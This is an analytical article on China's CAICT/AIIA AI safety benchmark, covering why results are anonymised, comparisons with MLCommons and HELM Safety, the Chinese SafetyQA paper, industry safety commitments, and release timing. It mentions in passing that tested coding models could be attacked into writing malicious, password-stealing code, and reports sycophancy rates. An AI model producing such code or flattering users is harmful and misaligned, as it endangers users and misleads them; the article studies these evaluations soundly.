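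CAICT also publishes results in long reports, sometimes months after the test. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT first published the coding results in full in its 58-page report of 24 November 2025, about four months after the July release. CAICT described the coding test set in another report, issued in January 2026. That report does not give the models' risk levels, so readers need both reports.

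The organisers could also have presented safety results at AIIA's plenary meetings, but there is no documented case of this. It is less likely for the first-quarter 2025 results because CAICT published them on 8 May, about a month after AIIA held its 14th plenary in Nanjing on 9 April. Officials could have previewed the results at that meeting, but nothing indicates that they did.

In Nanjing, AIIA did announce the first-quarter results of FactTesting, its capability benchmark. CAICT's Wei Kai presented them, according to Baidu Geek Talk's *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal* (2025), a republished post from Baidu's engineering blog. Baidu's Wenxin 4.5 came first in basic capabilities and its Wenxin X1 first in reasoning. By then FactTesting had completed six rounds and covered more than 200 models. AIIA planned to add image and video generation and early tests of agents.

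These rankings come from Baidu, which had an interest in publicising them. Its post gives no scores and names no other company's models, so it is unclear whether AIIA published a full ranking or only the leaders. The post shows that a developer could publicly link itself to a FactTesting result, but there is no known equivalent for the safety benchmark.

The two benchmarks may also be closely related. A second Baidu account, Baidu Tech Salon's *Release of the 'Fangsheng' Large Model Benchmark Results (Q1 2025)* (2025), treats FactTesting as another name for Fangsheng, the platform that absorbed the AI Safety Benchmark. If that is right, one system evaluates both capability and safety, but the organisers have published names only with the capability results. They have more reason to protect a company whose model gets a "high risk" rating than one that comes fifth in reasoning, because the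 rating could lose the company customers or attract a regulator's attention.

### The case for anonymity and the case against it

CAICT has no documented explanation for withholding names, but its recruitment of models suggests one. Participation appears to be voluntary, and firms join partly to show customers a good score. If every bad score became public, developers with doubts about their models would not take part, and the results would cover only developers who were confident in theirs. Anonymity can therefore make the sample more representative. It also lets companies advertise good scores and fix the problems behind bad ones privately, provided that CAICT tells each developer its own result, as it presumably does.

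This argument is much weaker for downloadable models, such as six of the eight in the first round, because CAICT can test them without the developer's agreement. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can refuse access or forbid testing in its terms of service.

For the coding test, publishing a model's name together with the attacks that worked on it would help criminals choose a target. CAICT could avoid this by withholding the attacks and publishing only the overall rating.

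Anonymity hurts buyers most. A bank choosing a coding model from Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek in July 2025 could learn that 11 of the 15 tested models were at medium or high risk, but not which four were safer. Outsiders also cannot check whether a developer has fixed a weakness, because there is no earlier public score to compare with the new one. A developer with a bad result is under no public pressure to improve, though CAICT may press it in private.

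Publishing a list of tested models, even without scores, would reduce these problems somewhat. Buyers who know that a company has a score can ask for it, and can learn something from a refusal. Without the list, which appears to be missing for the 26 models in the sycophancy round, buyers don't know which companies to ask.

Other testers publish names. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reproduces named scores from HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that combines five tests. DeepSeek's R1 averaged 0.87 out of 1, against 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On HarmBench, one of the five, R1 scored only 0.47, a weakness that is hard to see from its average. The institute's table has no scores for Zhipu's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max because Stanford had not evaluated them. Anonymity in Chinese tests matters more for these models because buyers have fewer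 named results from elsewhere.

Researchers working in China can also publish results openly. *LiveSecBench* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for Chinese-language models that draws on Chinese law and social norms. The researchers, from three Chinese universities and the company IntokenTech, had tested 18 models by late 2025 and put a leaderboard online. Academic teams have also published evaluations of named Chinese models. For example, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 alongside American models. These groups depend less on developers' cooperation than an industry alliance does.

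### How MLCommons handled anonymity

Like CAICT, MLCommons, an international industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, withheld names in a trial of its AILuminate safety test in Simplified Chinese. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems under labels such as "SUT 8", where "SUT" stands for "system under test". Three received the grade "Very Good", ten "Good" and two "Fair".

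MLCommons disclosed several things that are missing from the known accounts of CAICT's rounds. It said it kept systems anonymous because the benchmark was still under development. It also defined its grades. "Fair", for example, means more than 1.5 times as many unacceptable responses as a reference built from two of the safest small open-weight models, and "Poor" means more than three times as many. It is unclear where CAICT draws the line between medium and high risk. MLCommons also separated standalone models from complete systems with filters, and published a page of results by hazard type for individual anonymous systems, such as *SUT 13*.

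MLCommons named the systems it left out, which were models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA. They met its criteria, but their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. The results page does not name the 15 systems that were included, so some providers withdrew from a test that would not have named them. This shows that the worry about losing participants is realistic. CAICT's first release was more open about which models it tested and listed all eight.

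The reason MLCommons gave also applies only temporarily. Scores from a version 0.5 benchmark can be unreliable, which would make it unfair to publish them under a company's name. CAICT could have given the same reason in April 2024. The reason is weaker in the third year of CAICT's benchmark, although each new subject, such as sycophancy, brings a new and less proven test.

### Chinese SafetyQA and CAICT's independence

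CAICT staff co-wrote Chinese SafetyQA, a paper that publishes scores for named models. Tan and colleagues tested 38 models on 2,000 short factual questions about safety, on subjects such as Chinese law, discrimination and health. They left out political questions. Each model received an F-score, which combines the share of all questions it answered correctly with the share of attempted questions it answered correctly. The two shares are nearly equal because models rarely declined to answer.

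OpenAI's o1-preview came first with 73.1. Alibaba's Qwen-Max was second with 63.5 and ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k third with 63.1, and no other model reached the pass mark of 60. DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 55.1.

Ten of the 12 authors who built and ran the test worked at Alibaba, which came second, and the other two worked at CAICT. The researchers used four models, including Qwen-Max and o1-preview, to screen candidate questions, and removed any that all four answered correctly.

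That step probably hurt Qwen-Max. The researchers removed only questions that Qwen-Max had answered correctly, and models outside the group of four would have got some of them wrong, so the filter lowered the four models' scores relative to the others. A more serious concern is that Alibaba's staff chose the subjects and the standard answers, and may have made choices that suited what their own models knew. Qwen-Max led Doubao by about eight questions in 2,000, so even a slight advantage of this kind could explain its second place. However, Alibaba also published results for its weaker models, including a score of 22.2 for the small Qwen2.5-1.5B.

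Chinese SafetyQA shows that CAICT staff do not object to named scores in principle. CAICT might still not name models in its own benchmark, because writing malicious code is a more sensitive matter than knowing the law. The questions in Chinese SafetyQA are harmless, and a wrong answer is a factual mistake.

Alibaba and CAICT have also worked together on other safety projects. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT jointly own the *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* (2024), which they compiled with other industry bodies. In its January 2026 report, CAICT thanks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, among others, for guidance and support. So CAICT does not test Alibaba's models at arm's length. The July 2025 coding results suggest that this closeness did not stop CAICT from rating most of those models unfavourably, but CAICT did not say which ones.

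### Named companies in the safety commitments

AIIA does publish companies' names in one safety programme, its voluntary AI Safety Commitments. Seventeen companies signed these in December 2024, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek. The English translation, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), sets out six promises:

- set up a safety team and manage risks
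- test models before releasing or updating them
- protect data
- secure infrastructure
- be more transparent
- research the risks of newer technologies such as AI agents

By July 2025 there were 22 signatories. The phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms company ZTE had joined, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). That month 18 of the companies disclosed how they were carrying out the commitments, and CAICT and AIIA put 43 practices on a website. The practices cover areas such as safety team structure, methods for testing models by attacking them, and emergency procedures. Concordia AI found the disclosures relatively generic, with little detail about individual companies.

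These disclosures describe a company's practices rather than its model's behavior, which is what the tests measure. A company can truthfully report that it employs a team to attack its models before release, and its model may still write password-stealing code when a tester asks in the right way. A small laboratory with no formal safety team might also release a model that scores well.

The commitments don't require companies to publish test results either. The second is to test their models, and the fifth is to disclose their safety measures and their models' limitations. A company could make that disclosure in general terms without publishing any scores.

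The list of signatories also does not reliably show who took part in the benchmark. Of the eight developers in the first round, Alibaba, 360, Zhipu and SenseTime were among the first signatories, while Baichuan, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Meta were not. Baidu signed, but none of its models has a documented safety result.

In July 2025, CAICT led the release of an updated set of commitments and said it would work with signatories through disclosure and "test verification", according to its statement republished in Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Six months later, CAICT still described such verification as something the industry could do in future to ensure that companies' disclosures were true. The 43 practices are therefore best read as companies' own accounts.

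### How regular the releases have been

Ding wrote in 2025 that CAICT released new results every quarter. The known dates fit this fairly well up to mid-2025.

| Round | Results published | Days after the quarter ended |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 10 April 2024 | 10 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 30 July 2024 | 30 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
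| First quarter of 2025 | 8 May 2025 | 38 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 36 |

If the organisers released the third- and fourth-quarter results in the 282 days between 30 July 2024 and 8 May 2025, the average gap between releases was 94 days, or about a quarter. The coding results followed in July 2025, but it is unclear whether they carried a quarterly label.

After that, there is little evidence of a quarterly schedule. If the coding test was the second-quarter round of 2025, the four quarters between it and the sycophancy round have no documented results. CAICT may have skipped some rounds or published results that received little attention. The organisers label their rounds as quarterly, but it is unconfirmed whether they published every quarter after mid-2025.

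Even so, the benchmark has outlasted at least two Chinese rivals. When Ding checked them for ChinAI in 2025, SuperCLUE-Safety had last been updated in January 2024 and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Flames in December 2023.

### Whether the releases show a trend

In the same 2025 review, Ding judged that the scope of CAICT's updates was shrinking, from a wide range of subjects in the first round to only hallucination in the latest. He repeated this view in ChinAI after reading part of CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance. Later in 2026 he turned to CAICT's separate November 2025 research report, which contains the coding results, and withdrew the view in ChinAI. He wrote that he had missed the tests of coding models and so had "wrongly determined" that the scope had shrunk.

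The correction is right that the benchmark as a whole has become broader, and it has since added sycophancy as well. But the original observation still partly holds, because individual releases have become narrower, with each known release since the start of 2025 covering a single subject. Ding's mistake also shows how hard the benchmark is to follow. CAICT didn't publish the coding results in full until months after his review, and even a specialist who reads Chinese initially overlooked them.

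The releases would show whether Chinese models were becoming safer or less safe only if the organisers had asked the same questions, tested the same models and scored them in the same way each time, or had at least adjusted for the changes.

The questions changed in almost every known round. The organisers moved from the first round's mix of subjects to deliberate attacks, and then to hallucination, coding and sycophancy. A lower score in a later round therefore does not necessarily mean a model is less safe.

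The models tested also changed between rounds. A trend in the industry's safety has to include new models, but the inconsistent selection of developers is a problem. The first round covered eight developers and the coding test covered three, while the selection for the 2026 round is unknown.

The scoring is also inconsistent. The first round produced responsibility and safety scores, the coding test produced risk levels, and the latest round produced sycophancy rates. These measures can't be converted into one another. For example, the later average sycophancy rate of 9.4% doesn't show an improvement on the earlier hallucination rates of "above 10%", because a model can resist pressure well and still get facts wrong.

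None of the three conditions holds, so the published results cannot show a trend. Naming the models would not be enough, because scores from different tests would still not be comparable. CAICT could measure a trend without naming anyone by keeping a fixed set of secret questions in every round and publishing the average score of developers' latest models. It could also retest a few old downloadable models each time. Those models do not change, so a drop in their scores would show how much harder the test had become.
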